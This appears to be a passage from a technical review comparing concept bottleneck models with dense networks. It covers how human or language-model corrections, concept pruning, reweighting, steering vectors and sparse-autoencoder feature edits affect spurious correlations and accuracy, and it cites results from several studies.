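Before weighting, 95% of the landbirds and 5% of the waterbirds had land backgrounds. After weighting, the shares were about 88% and 39%. The shares would be equal if background and class were independent, so the weights weaken the link between them but don't remove it.

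The third step alters images that fit the shortcut. An image with a low weight has a high probability of alteration,

$$p_i=\left(\frac{u_{\max}-u_i}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is usually 2. For a post-hoc bottleneck, the method blends the photograph with a picture of one of the marked concepts, in proportions of three to one, and keeps the class label. A waterbird on a lake might get a faint overlay of bamboo. Enouen and Galhotra added this step because training can become unstable when a few images, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, have very large weights.

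Finally, the method retrains the label predictor on the altered and weighted images. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the students' choices, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Post-hoc bottleneck | Landbirds and waterbirds | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 84.5% ± 2.2 |
| Marked concepts deleted | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 73.9% ± 15.0 |
| Deleted, then retrained | 33.2% ± 6.4 | 84.4% ± 2.7 |
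| Weights only | 55.6% ± 15.2 | 87.3% ± 1.8 |
| Altered images only | 25.9% ± 11.4 | 86.3% ± 4.5 |
| CBDebug | 51.9% ± 16.2 | 89.3% ± 1.3 |

CBDebug doubled worst-group accuracy on birds. The weights produced that gain, since altering images alone had no effect. The weights alone did slightly better than CBDebug, but the difference was small compared with the variation between sessions. On cats and dogs, CBDebug beat the weights alone by two points, a little more than either standard deviation.

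Enouen and Galhotra did not run CBDebug with randomly chosen concepts, so it is unclear how much the students' choices contributed. The students often disagreed, with average agreement between two students who checked the same model at 51.4% on birds and 44.8% on cats and dogs. The results for PIP-Net, a model whose concepts are recurring image patches instead of words, allow an indirect comparison with a method that uses no human input and guesses the shortcut from the course of training. On birds, CBDebug raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 79.4%, and the other method raised it to 75.4%. On cats and dogs, CBDebug raised it from 52.4% to 57.3%, and the other method raised it to 56.0%.

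CBDebug also differs from deleting a weight. It needs the training images and their labels, and it can change every weight in the label predictor, so a user can't work out its effects beforehand. The concept names only indicate which images should count for more. After CBDebug, the bird model's most important concepts for waterbirds included "orange eyes" and "orange nape". These are at least parts of a bird, but nobody tested whether the scores depend on eyes and napes.

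### A language model as the editor

Enouen and Galhotra repeated the experiment, replacing the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model that was already dated by then. They asked it whether each concept was spurious, giving it only the concept's name and a description of the task. It removed more concepts than the students did. Because this feedback cost little, they could add two tasks, recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs and recognising malignant skin lesions. The table gives worst-group accuracy for every task except skin lesions, for which it gives the area under the ROC curve.

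| Task | Unedited | Deleted | Deleted, then retrained | Weights only | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds and waterbirds | 25.8% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 61.9% | 58.3% |
| Cats and dogs | 84.5% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 84.1% | 87.5% |
| Blond hair | 8.7% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Skin lesions | 39.3% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 52.6% | 58.0% |

The language model's choices worked about as well as the students' on the two shared tasks. The concept names alone were enough to identify the shortcuts, since a name like "lake" obviously doesn't describe part of a bird. The skin results are all poor, given that guessing would score 50%. On blond hair, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by more than 40 points but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%, a loss that some developers might not accept.

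Deletion alone sharply reduced some models' accuracy. On blond hair, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 19.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, which suggests that the model gave almost everyone the same label. The bird models behaved similarly. Their worst-group accuracy was close to zero every time, while average accuracy varied by about 20 points between models. This would happen if deletion led some models to label nearly every bird a landbird and others a waterbird.

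### Why the pruning results conflict

The most likely explanation is rescaling. Enouen and Galhotra set weights to zero and left the rest of the label predictor as it was. With CLIP scores, this can upset the balance between classes on every image, including images without the deleted concept. Take an invented model that predicts "waterbird" when

$$10\times\text{lake}+10\times\text{webbed feet}-4.1$$

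is above zero. Each concept scores 0.25 when it is present and 0.15 when it is absent, since CLIP scores rarely fall to zero.

| Photograph | Original score | "Lake" deleted | Deleted and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on a lake | 0.9 (right) | −1.6 (wrong) | 0.9 (right) |
| Waterbird on land | −0.1 (wrong) | −1.6 (wrong) | 0.9 (right) |
| Landbird on a lake | −0.1 (right) | −2.6 (right) | −1.1 (right) |
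| Landbird on land | −1.1 (right) | −2.6 (right) | −1.1 (right) |

Training had set the constant, −4.1, to offset two concepts. With one removed, the constant is too negative and the model classifies every bird as a landbird. Rescaling doubles the weight on "webbed feet", which offsets the constant again and in this case fixes the model completely. Neither study tested refitting only the constants, which would be a more direct remedy.

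This explanation also fits the experiment in which Rao and colleagues improved a bird classifier by deleting background concepts without rescaling. Their concept values came from a sparse autoencoder, so most were exactly zero on any given image. Deleting a concept has no effect on images where its value is already zero.

Enouen and Galhotra offer the number of concepts as another explanation. Their post-hoc bottlenecks used so few concepts that a student could delete most of what a model relied on. PIP-Net used 100 to 200 concepts, and deletion improved its worst-group accuracy by about 2.5 points on both tasks. But PIP-Net differs from a post-hoc bottleneck in many other ways, and Enouen and Galhotra didn't vary the number of concepts within one kind of model.

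The 30 volunteers deleted a concept for one class only, whereas the students deleted it for the whole task. If a model puts weight on "feathers" when recognising keyboards, deleting that weight for keyboards is sensible, but deleting it for every class would also make birds harder to recognise. Deleting a background concept from both bird classes is less risky, because the concept doesn't help to identify either bird.

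The choice of accuracy measure probably matters less. The volunteers' edits barely reduced accuracy on the other four classes, so their gains didn't come from just favouring the affected class. The models were built on different versions of CLIP and also differed in how much they relied on a shortcut. The cat and dog model began with 84.5% accuracy in its worst group, so deleting concepts could lower that accuracy by more than it could raise it.

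### What people do when they can correct concepts

People have gained much less from correcting concept values than simulated corrections suggest, even though looking at one image to correct a value seems easier than judging which concepts to delete for the task in general.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, with 705 participants in two studies. In one study people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they told apart two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, either alone, with a CBM's predicted label, with the label and the CBM's six concept values, or with the ability to change those values and watch the label update. The CBM was right on eight of the ten.

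| Help from the CBM | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who could change concept values were at most one percentage point more accurate than people who could only see them. About a third of those who could change values never did. On sparrows, people were right 88% of the time on items where they changed at least one value and 79% of the time on the rest, but there was no such difference on emails. When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never changed anything, the accuracy of those who could change values rose to 86% on sparrows, significantly higher than with the label alone. Part of this gain could be because more motivated people may be more likely to make changes. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation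 explains all of it, because the same exclusion made no difference on emails.

Participants changed wrong concept values more often than right ones. They changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones on emails, and 33% and 5% on sparrows. But most concept values are usually right, so even a low rate of unnecessary changes can add more errors than the useful changes fix. At these rates, changes left in place would make the email values more accurate only if at least 29% of them had been wrong to begin with, and the sparrow values only if at least 13% had been. Email concepts such as "time pressure" are also partly a matter of opinion, whereas anyone can check whether a sparrow's chest is striped. The sparrow study favoured the CBM in this respect, because the researchers chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand.

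People also change concept values for reasons other than correcting them. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a CBM for skin lesions to 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Seven of them made 93 changes, of which 45 looked like experiments to see how the model would respond. Only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes mostly improved or preserved the accuracy of the concept values, but did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate overall. The doctors who made changes diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly themselves, and those who made none diagnosed 78.0% correctly.

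Furby and colleagues ran a second study with 104 people playing Blackjack, in which a CBM read the cards and suggested moves. Players' corrections tended to help a model that misread some cards and to hurt one that almost never did. Furby and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to a mismatch between the concepts people consider important and those the model weights heavily. Bogani and colleagues point to the study's design. It had only 13 players per group, and it asked them to set yes-or-no concepts with a continuous slider, so a player could set "the dealer has a ten" to 0.6, which is hard to interpret.

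### Uncertain and mistaken corrections

Sometimes a person can't be sure of a concept, for instance when the bird's tail is out of view. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, were the first to study how concept-based models handle this uncertainty. The original annotators of the CUB birds had marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and Collins and colleagues used these marks to simulate uncertain corrections. The results depended heavily on the number they chose to represent "probably", and also on how they divided the remaining probability among the other answers. Someone unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed may be certain that it isn't round, and corrections that still assigned some probability to "round" were much less useful.

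Collins and colleagues asked 89 people to give probabilities for every attribute of two birds each. People tended to give probabilities that were too low for unlikely attributes and too high for likely ones, often rounding to 0 or 100. When these answers were used as corrections, some fixed a wrong prediction, but others made a right one wrong. Training models on uncertain labels helped only partly, and in simulations too much uncertainty in training did harm. Corrections worked much better when the researchers pooled the annotators' answers for a whole species than when they used answers about the individual bird. Most simulated corrections on birds use such pooled labels.

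*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared several designs and found that those that gained the most accuracy from correct concept values also lost the most from wrong ones. One would expect this if the label depends on the concepts, and it means that the editor's reliability matters more when a bottleneck is easier to edit.

An ordinary concept intervention takes no account of reliability. Suppose a model gives a bone spur a probability of 97%, and a radiologist who is right 90% of the time says there is none. If the two make mistakes independently and the model's probability is well calibrated, the chance that the spur is there is

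$$\frac{0.97\times0.10}{0.97\times0.10+0.03\times0.90}\approx78\%.$$

The intervention would nevertheless set the value to zero.

### Models that decide when to ask

One response is to let the model choose which corrections to request. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, add an extra output, "ask the expert", to the predictor of each concept and of the label. For a variable with true value $k$, model output $m$ and expert answer $h$, training aims to minimise an approximation to the loss

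$$\mathbf 1[m\neq\text{ask}]\;\mathbf 1[m\neq k]+\mathbf 1[m=\text{ask}]\,\big(\lambda+\mathbf 1[h\neq k]\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is here the cost of a question. The loss is lowest when the model asks only if its own chance of error exceeds the expert's by more than $\lambda$. At the 3.4% error rate of Koh and colleagues' bird models, with $\lambda=0.05$, even a perfect expert would not be worth asking about a typical attribute. The model would save its questions for the few attributes that it finds hard.

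Learning this requires the expert's own answers on the training images, including the mistakes. For one photograph of a sparrow half hidden by grass, the trained model selected only five of the 112 attributes for the expert to answer, including the partly covered underparts and the barely visible back. Not all of the expert's answers were correct, but they changed the predicted species from a wrong one to the right one.

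Across the whole bird dataset, a model that could ask an expert about concepts did no better than a version that could ask only for the species. Pugnana and colleagues simulated the expert's answers about concepts from the original annotators' stated uncertainty, and concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%. The simulated expert always named the species correctly, which made that question unusually valuable, whereas a person who was unsure about the colour of a bird's belly would often be unsure about its species too.

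## Direct comparisons with interventions on dense networks

Nearly all results so far come from bottleneck models alone, so they can't show whether a dense network would respond worse to the same edits. Koh and colleagues expected it would, because they saw no clear way to alter its activations so that only one concept changes.

### What probes can read

They trained linear probes on the layers of a dense network and compared the probes' concept predictions with those of their CBMs. This comparison tested how well concepts could be read from the network, but it did not test changing them.

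| Measure | Probe on the dense network | CBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Bird attributes predicted wrongly | 9.3% | 3.1% to 3.4% |
| Error on X-ray concepts (RMSE) | 0.68 | 0.53 to 0.54 |

The probe got about 10 of a bird's 112 attributes wrong, and the CBMs got about 4 wrong. Both used the same images, the same concept labels and almost the same architecture. But training can adjust all of a CBM's layers to the concepts, whereas the probe used activations trained only to predict the label. The result shows that training on concepts makes them easier to read, but Koh and colleagues didn't try to edit a dense network, so it doesn't show that one is hard to edit.

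They also trained a network to predict the concepts and the species side by side from shared layers. It had the lowest species error of all their models, 16.2%. But overwriting a concept prediction doesn't change the species prediction, because the network doesn't use the predicted concepts to predict the species. Even accurate concept predictions are useless for editing if the label doesn't depend on them.

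### Editing activations through a probe

In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) found a way to make the edit that Koh and colleagues had seen no clear way to make. They split a trained dense network into a first part, $h$, which turns an input into an activation $z=h(x)$, and a second part, $g$, which turns that activation into a label.

The method has three steps. The first is to train a probe $q$ to predict the concepts from $z$, using a small validation set with concept labels. In the second step, a person supplies the desired concept values $c'$, and the method searches for a new activation that the probe reads as $c'$ but that is still close to the original:

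$$z'=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\;\lambda\,L_C\big(q(\tilde z),\,c'\big)+d(z,\tilde z).$$

$L_C$ measures the mismatch between the probe's output and the desired values, $d$ is a distance, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the mismatch. The third step feeds $z'$ into the rest of the network, which gives the new label $g(z')$. In one example, a network misclassified a grizzly bear as an otter, and correcting a few concepts such as "fierce" and "timid" changed the prediction to grizzly bear.

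In the list $c'$, corrected concepts get their true values, and all others keep the values the probe originally predicted. The search therefore penalizes changes to uncorrected concepts, which partly achieves the goal of changing "that concept alone".

An invented example shows the drawback. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $z=(2,1)$. The probe's score for "bone spur" is the first number, its score for "narrow joint space" is the sum of both, and a positive score means "present". Both concepts therefore count as present, with scores of 2 and 3. A radiologist sees no bone spur and wants to change that score to −2.

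| Requirement | Nearest activation | Distance moved | Narrow joint space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spur at −2 | (−2, 1) | 4 | −1 (absent) |
| Bone spur at −2, joint space unchanged | (−2, 5) | 5.7 | 3 (present) |

The simpler edit also unintentionally removes the narrow joint space. Preserving it takes a larger edit, which may produce an activation unlike any from training. Laguna and colleagues saw such a shift on artificial data. With $\lambda=0.2$, most edited activations stayed among the normal ones, but with $\lambda=0.4$ many did not. Higher values made corrections more effective, and the main experiments used 0.8.

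The penalty protects only the concepts that the probe predicts, and only to the extent that those predictions are accurate. Laguna and colleagues warn that edits through an inaccurate probe are likely to be spurious and may do harm. The effect of an edit on the label is also harder to predict than in a CBM with a linear label predictor, where a user can calculate it from one weight. In a dense network, the edited activation passes through several more layers, so the user has to run the network to see the effect.

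### Training a dense network to accept corrections

Laguna and colleagues also gave a formal definition of intervenability. For a dense network it is the average fall in loss after the edit:

$$\mathbb E\big[L_Y\big(g(h(x)),y\big)-L_Y\big(g(z'),y\big)\big].$$

Because a computer can differentiate this quantity, a developer can train the network to increase it. The general objective is

$$\min\;\mathbb E\big[(1-\beta)\,L_Y\big(g(h(x)),y\big)+\beta\,L_Y\big(g(z'),y\big)\big],$$

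where $\beta$ sets how much the predictions after correction count. The experiments used $\beta=1$. In that case, only the second part of the network changes, while the first part and the probe stay fixed.

Laguna and colleagues corrected a random half of the concepts each time during this fine-tuning, so the network learned to handle partial corrections. They needed concept labels only for the validation set, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga needed them throughout training to make an ordinary network correctable with a training loss.

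They compared the result with a joint CBM and with a post-hoc bottleneck fitted to the same dense network. The table summarises how the models responded to simulated corrections.

| Data | Dense network, unmodified | Dense network, fine-tuned | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, concepts determine the label | Gained much less than the CBM | About level with the CBM | Gained a lot |
| Artificial, most concepts missing | Better than the CBM | Gained more than the unmodified network | Worst of the three |
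| Animals | Gained | Better than the CBM | Gained a lot |
| Birds | Gained | Gained considerably more | Did very well |
| CIFAR-10, concept labels from CLIP | Gained | Gained more | Not trained |
| Chest X-rays, two collections | No gain | Better than the CBM | Worse than the fine-tuned network |

The chest X-rays are the most informative case. The concepts were 13 entries from radiologists' reports, such as fractures and fluid around the lungs, and the label was whether the X-ray showed any finding. These values vary from patient to patient, so unlike the species-level values for animals and birds, they don't reveal the label. On the larger X-ray collection, the fine-tuned network predicted the label best even before any correction, with an area under the ROC curve of 80.8%, compared with 78.9% for the unmodified network and 76.5% for the CBM.

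On the X-rays, a probe on the unmodified network predicted the concepts about as well as the CBM did by area under the ROC curve (74.3% against 74.4%), but less well by average precision, which is more sensitive to rare concepts (17.0% against 22.4%). Editing through a probe didn't improve the unmodified network's labels, so Koh and colleagues were right that a good probe doesn't guarantee a useful edit. But fine-tuning the later layers was enough to make the edits improve the labels.

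CBMs kept an advantage on the artificial dataset in which the named concepts fully determined the label. There, the CBM responded to corrections much better than the unmodified network and predicted the concepts better than a probe on either dense network, with an area under the ROC curve of 83.7% against 71.6%. On the bird dataset, fine-tuning visibly lowered the dense network's accuracy before any concepts were corrected, which Laguna and colleagues attribute to a weak link between the named attributes and what the network had learned.

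The result reversed when most concepts were missing. In that case, the artificial label depended on 120 yes-or-no factors, of which only 30 had names. A strict CBM cannot use the other 90, while a dense network can still use whatever it has learned about them.

### How equal the comparison was

The models were trained on the same images and had nearly the same architecture, but they didn't have the same number of concept labels. On the larger X-ray collection, the CBM had concept labels for about 43,000 training images, while the fine-tuning used about 5,400. The CBM did worse despite this advantage. On the artificial data with complete concepts, corrections to the fine-tuned network still helped when Laguna and colleagues cut the validation set to 50 examples. A CBM trained on equally small sets did worse, but it also had to learn to predict the label from those few examples, whereas the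 dense network had already learned this from 30,000.

The training, however, favoured the dense network, which was fine-tuned on simulated corrections while the CBM was not. Training a CBM on random partial corrections as well would show whether the dense network's advantage comes from its architecture or from this training. On artificial data and the larger X-ray collection, Laguna and colleagues found that independent training, in which the label predictor learns from true concept values, gave results comparable to joint training. Training on fully correct values therefore doesn't seem to close the gap.

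The comparison with the post-hoc bottleneck is fairer, because both methods start from the same trained network and use the same small set of concept labels. Corrections were more effective in the fine-tuned network. In the post-hoc bottleneck, they lowered performance on the artificial data with missing concepts. On the X-rays, they helped slightly, made no difference or did harm. Adding a residual pathway didn't make corrections more effective. When important concepts are missing, adapting the end of a network may therefore work better than replacing it with a bottleneck.

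The results for unmodified networks also depend on how the edit is made. When Laguna and colleagues measured distance by the angle between activations, corrections slightly lowered the unmodified network's performance on animals but still improved the fine-tuned network's. All these results are averages, so they don't show how many predictions the corrections made worse.

### Missed medical hazards

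*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and did count fixed and broken predictions separately. The models had to classify 400 patient messages by whether they called for action. Of these, 144 described a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. A physician had written half of the messages, and the other half came from real patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

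The concept bottleneck model was Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which has 33,732 named concepts. For each message, Basu and colleagues chose the 20 concepts most associated with the message's type of hazard and set them to fixed values. The dense model was Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which they edited in three ways.

One was a steering vector, a direction added to the model's activations while it writes its answer. They took the average activation for hazards that Qwen had caught, $\bar h_{\text{caught}}$, and for those it had missed, $\bar h_{\text{missed}}$, and used the direction from the second to the first:

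$$v=\frac{\bar h_{\text{caught}}-\bar h_{\text{missed}}}{\lVert\bar h_{\text{caught}}-\bar h_{\text{missed}}\rVert},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v.$$

Activation patching applied the same idea at a neighbouring layer. The third method set the 20 sparse autoencoder features most associated with hazards to their average values for caught hazards. The counts for Steerling cover only the physician's messages.

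| Model and edit | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to high but realistic values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
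| Qwen, steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Editing the concepts broke more detections than it fixed, and the results did not differ significantly from those for random concepts ($p=0.84$). The 17 corrections in the first row can hardly have come from the concepts' meaning, because setting hazard concepts to zero should make a model less likely to report a hazard.

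Chance may explain most of the changes. After random concepts were set to zero, Steerling reported 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously caught. These rates are similar, so its earlier answer seems to have hardly mattered. Basu and colleagues generated the baseline answers with random sampling, so even a trivial edit could have changed many of them.

Steerling could also barely do the task. Before any edit, it reported a hazard in 35% of the hazardous messages and 30% of the harmless ones. Its concept values were close to zero almost everywhere, and the selected concepts averaged 0.053 for caught hazards and 0.051 for missed ones. Basu and colleagues conclude that the named concepts contribute very little to the model's computation. If so, the experiment tested a model that largely bypasses its bottleneck.

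The steering vector at strength 10 gave the best result, a net gain of 15 detected hazards, but the experiment favoured it. Basu and colleagues computed the vector from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, whereas they chose Steerling's concepts for each message using only the other messages. They also ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, a random direction fixed 3 misses but lost 9 correct detections, while the steering vector had a net gain of 10, so the vector's direction probably matters.

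Some of the misses that the vector fixed may have been scoring errors, which it could have fixed just by changing the wording. The program that scored the answers looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and did not count advice to contact "the patient's" doctor. A better program counted 39 misses for Qwen before editing, instead of 79. The counts also leave out the 256 harmless messages, where a vector that makes the model recommend urgent care more often would cause false alarms.

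Basu and colleagues emphasise that a probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an area under the ROC curve of 98.2%, although the model reported only 45% of the hazards. They call this a gap between knowledge and action. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones. A probe that detected only who wrote each message would therefore score about 83%.

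This comparison shows that a model can have tens of thousands of named concepts without giving users useful control over its answers. It uses much the same messages for both models, but the models, their training and the edits all differ, so it can't show that dense models are easier to edit than CBMs.

### Removing gender from a classifier of biographies

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on a spurious concept, gender, using the same language model for both. The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

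Their method, SHIFT, removes features from a dense network. It finds the features with sparse autoencoders, and keeps whatever they fail to capture of each activation as an error term. The next step is to estimate how much each feature matters to the classifier. If $m$ is a measure of the classifier's performance and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, the feature's effect is

$$m(x\mid f_i=0)-m(x),$$

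the change in performance when the feature is set to zero. Calculating this separately for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues approximated it with gradients. They found 67 influential features, looked at the text on which each was most active, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. Many of these responded to words associated with women. Setting the 55 features to zero gave the edited classifier, which a developer can then train further on the original biased data.

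The bottleneck baseline scores how closely the language model's representation of a biography matches each concept vector in a set, then trains a classifier on those scores alone. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
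| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The bottleneck removed much of the reliance on gender, and SHIFT removed more. After further training, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used a biography of a female professor or a male nurse.

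Enouen and Galhotra's retrained bottlenecks took the same shortcut through other concepts, a problem that CBDebug tries to solve by reweighting the data. Given that result, it is surprising that SHIFT's classifier didn't return to gender after further training. One likely reason is that Marks and colleagues had removed most of the influential features, leaving few substitutes.

Two controls suggest that the autoencoder and the human judgement both mattered. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the network's individual neurons, so they instead used the balanced data to find the 55 neurons most responsible for predicting gender. Disabling those neurons raised worst-group accuracy to only 41.5%. Disabling 55 autoencoder features chosen in the same way gave 62.9%, which was still lower than the accuracy with features that people had chosen by interpreting them.

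SHIFT and the bottleneck used the same language model, training biographies and test set, but SHIFT also required trained autoencoders, additional text and a person's judgement of 67 features. A closer comparison would give the same person the same amount of time to choose or prune the bottleneck's concepts. The experiment also covers only one pair of professions and a very small language model, with 70 million parameters.

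SHIFT's version of a residual pathway is its error term, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations and which nobody can inspect feature by feature. Removing the error terms from the network's main activations severely disrupted the network. Basu and colleagues also passed activations through an autoencoder, a small one trained on only their 400 messages, so it is puzzling that no answer changed in any condition. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but the edit may instead never have taken effect.

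### Removing attention heads and changing weights

SHIFT was inspired by work on images. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) interpreted CLIP's attention heads, the units that combine information from different parts of an image, and removed undesired ones, including on the task of telling landbirds from waterbirds. The removal changes a dense network without adding a bottleneck, and it serves the same purpose as the pruning by Rao and colleagues, who deleted background concepts from a CLIP bottleneck. Separate experiments can't show which edit works better. A direct comparison would require the same version of CLIP, the same photographs and the same person choosing what to remove.

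A more recent method makes the change permanent by editing the weights. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before a network's last layer, picks a feature and rescales the last layer's weights:

$$w'_{ij}=w_{ij}\,\max\big(0,\;1\pm\alpha\lvert c_j\rvert\big).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting unit $j$ to class $i$, $c_j$ is the feature's contribution to unit $j$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. A minus sign suppresses the feature and a plus sign strengthens it. Several features can share a unit, so shrinking the unit's weights may also weaken other features.

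On a task with ten classes of everyday object, suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and hardly affected the other classes. This is a fairly easy test, since a developer can disable a class in any classifier by lowering that class's constant term. Suppressing a "tower" feature was a more useful test. It lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which look like columns, but left churches largely unaffected, probably because the network can also recognise churches by features such as stained glass. It also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, a side effect that no one would predict from the feature's name.

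Flovik compared SALVE with two other ways of editing the same kind of network. One was ROME, which was designed to change facts in language models, and the other added an autoencoder direction to the activations. Like SALVE, both disabled the chosen class with little damage elsewhere. The comparison didn't include a concept bottleneck model, so it shows only that several methods can make this kind of global edit in a dense network.

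### Bottlenecks built from a network's own features

Sparse autoencoders also make the distinction between concept bottleneck models and dense networks less clear, because a developer can turn the features an autoencoder finds into a bottleneck. Rao and colleagues did this with CLIP, as did *Concepts from Representations*. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to other image networks.

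De Santis and colleagues first use an autoencoder to find features in a trained network. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 names each feature after seeing ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't activate it, then labels about 1,000 images for each named concept. The researchers use these labels to train a new concept predictor on top of the frozen network, followed by a sparse linear label predictor. They train on labels instead of using the autoencoder's features directly as the bottleneck because they regard a name as only a hypothesis about what a feature does. Training on the labels ties the concept value more closely to its name.

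To make the comparison fair, each model was limited in its number of contributing concepts, which is the average number needed to account for 95% of the total contributions to a class's score. The table gives accuracy with this limit set to five.

| Images | Dense network | Bottleneck from its own features | Best other bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
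| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new bottleneck lost between 3 and 7 points compared with the dense network it came from, less than any other bottleneck. All but one of the bottlenecks, which needs CLIP, shared that dense network, but their concept labels came from different models. The new bottleneck's advantage could therefore come partly from better labelling by GPT-4.1.

The same experiments exposed a serious problem in VLG-CBM, which normally searches an image only for concepts listed for that image's true class. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, the model still almost matched the dense network on birds while using only one or two concepts per prediction. If training marks a concept as present only in images of one species, the concept is nearly equivalent to a label for that species. Deleting it would stop the model from recognising the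 species, whatever the concept's name. De Santis and colleagues therefore used a version of VLG-CBM that searches every image for every concept.

High accuracy with few concepts is weak evidence that edits work. De Santis and colleagues give only one example of an edit, on a photograph of a skin lesion. The model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. Setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction. They did not measure how often such corrections succeed, or whether removing the same feature from the original network would have worked as well.
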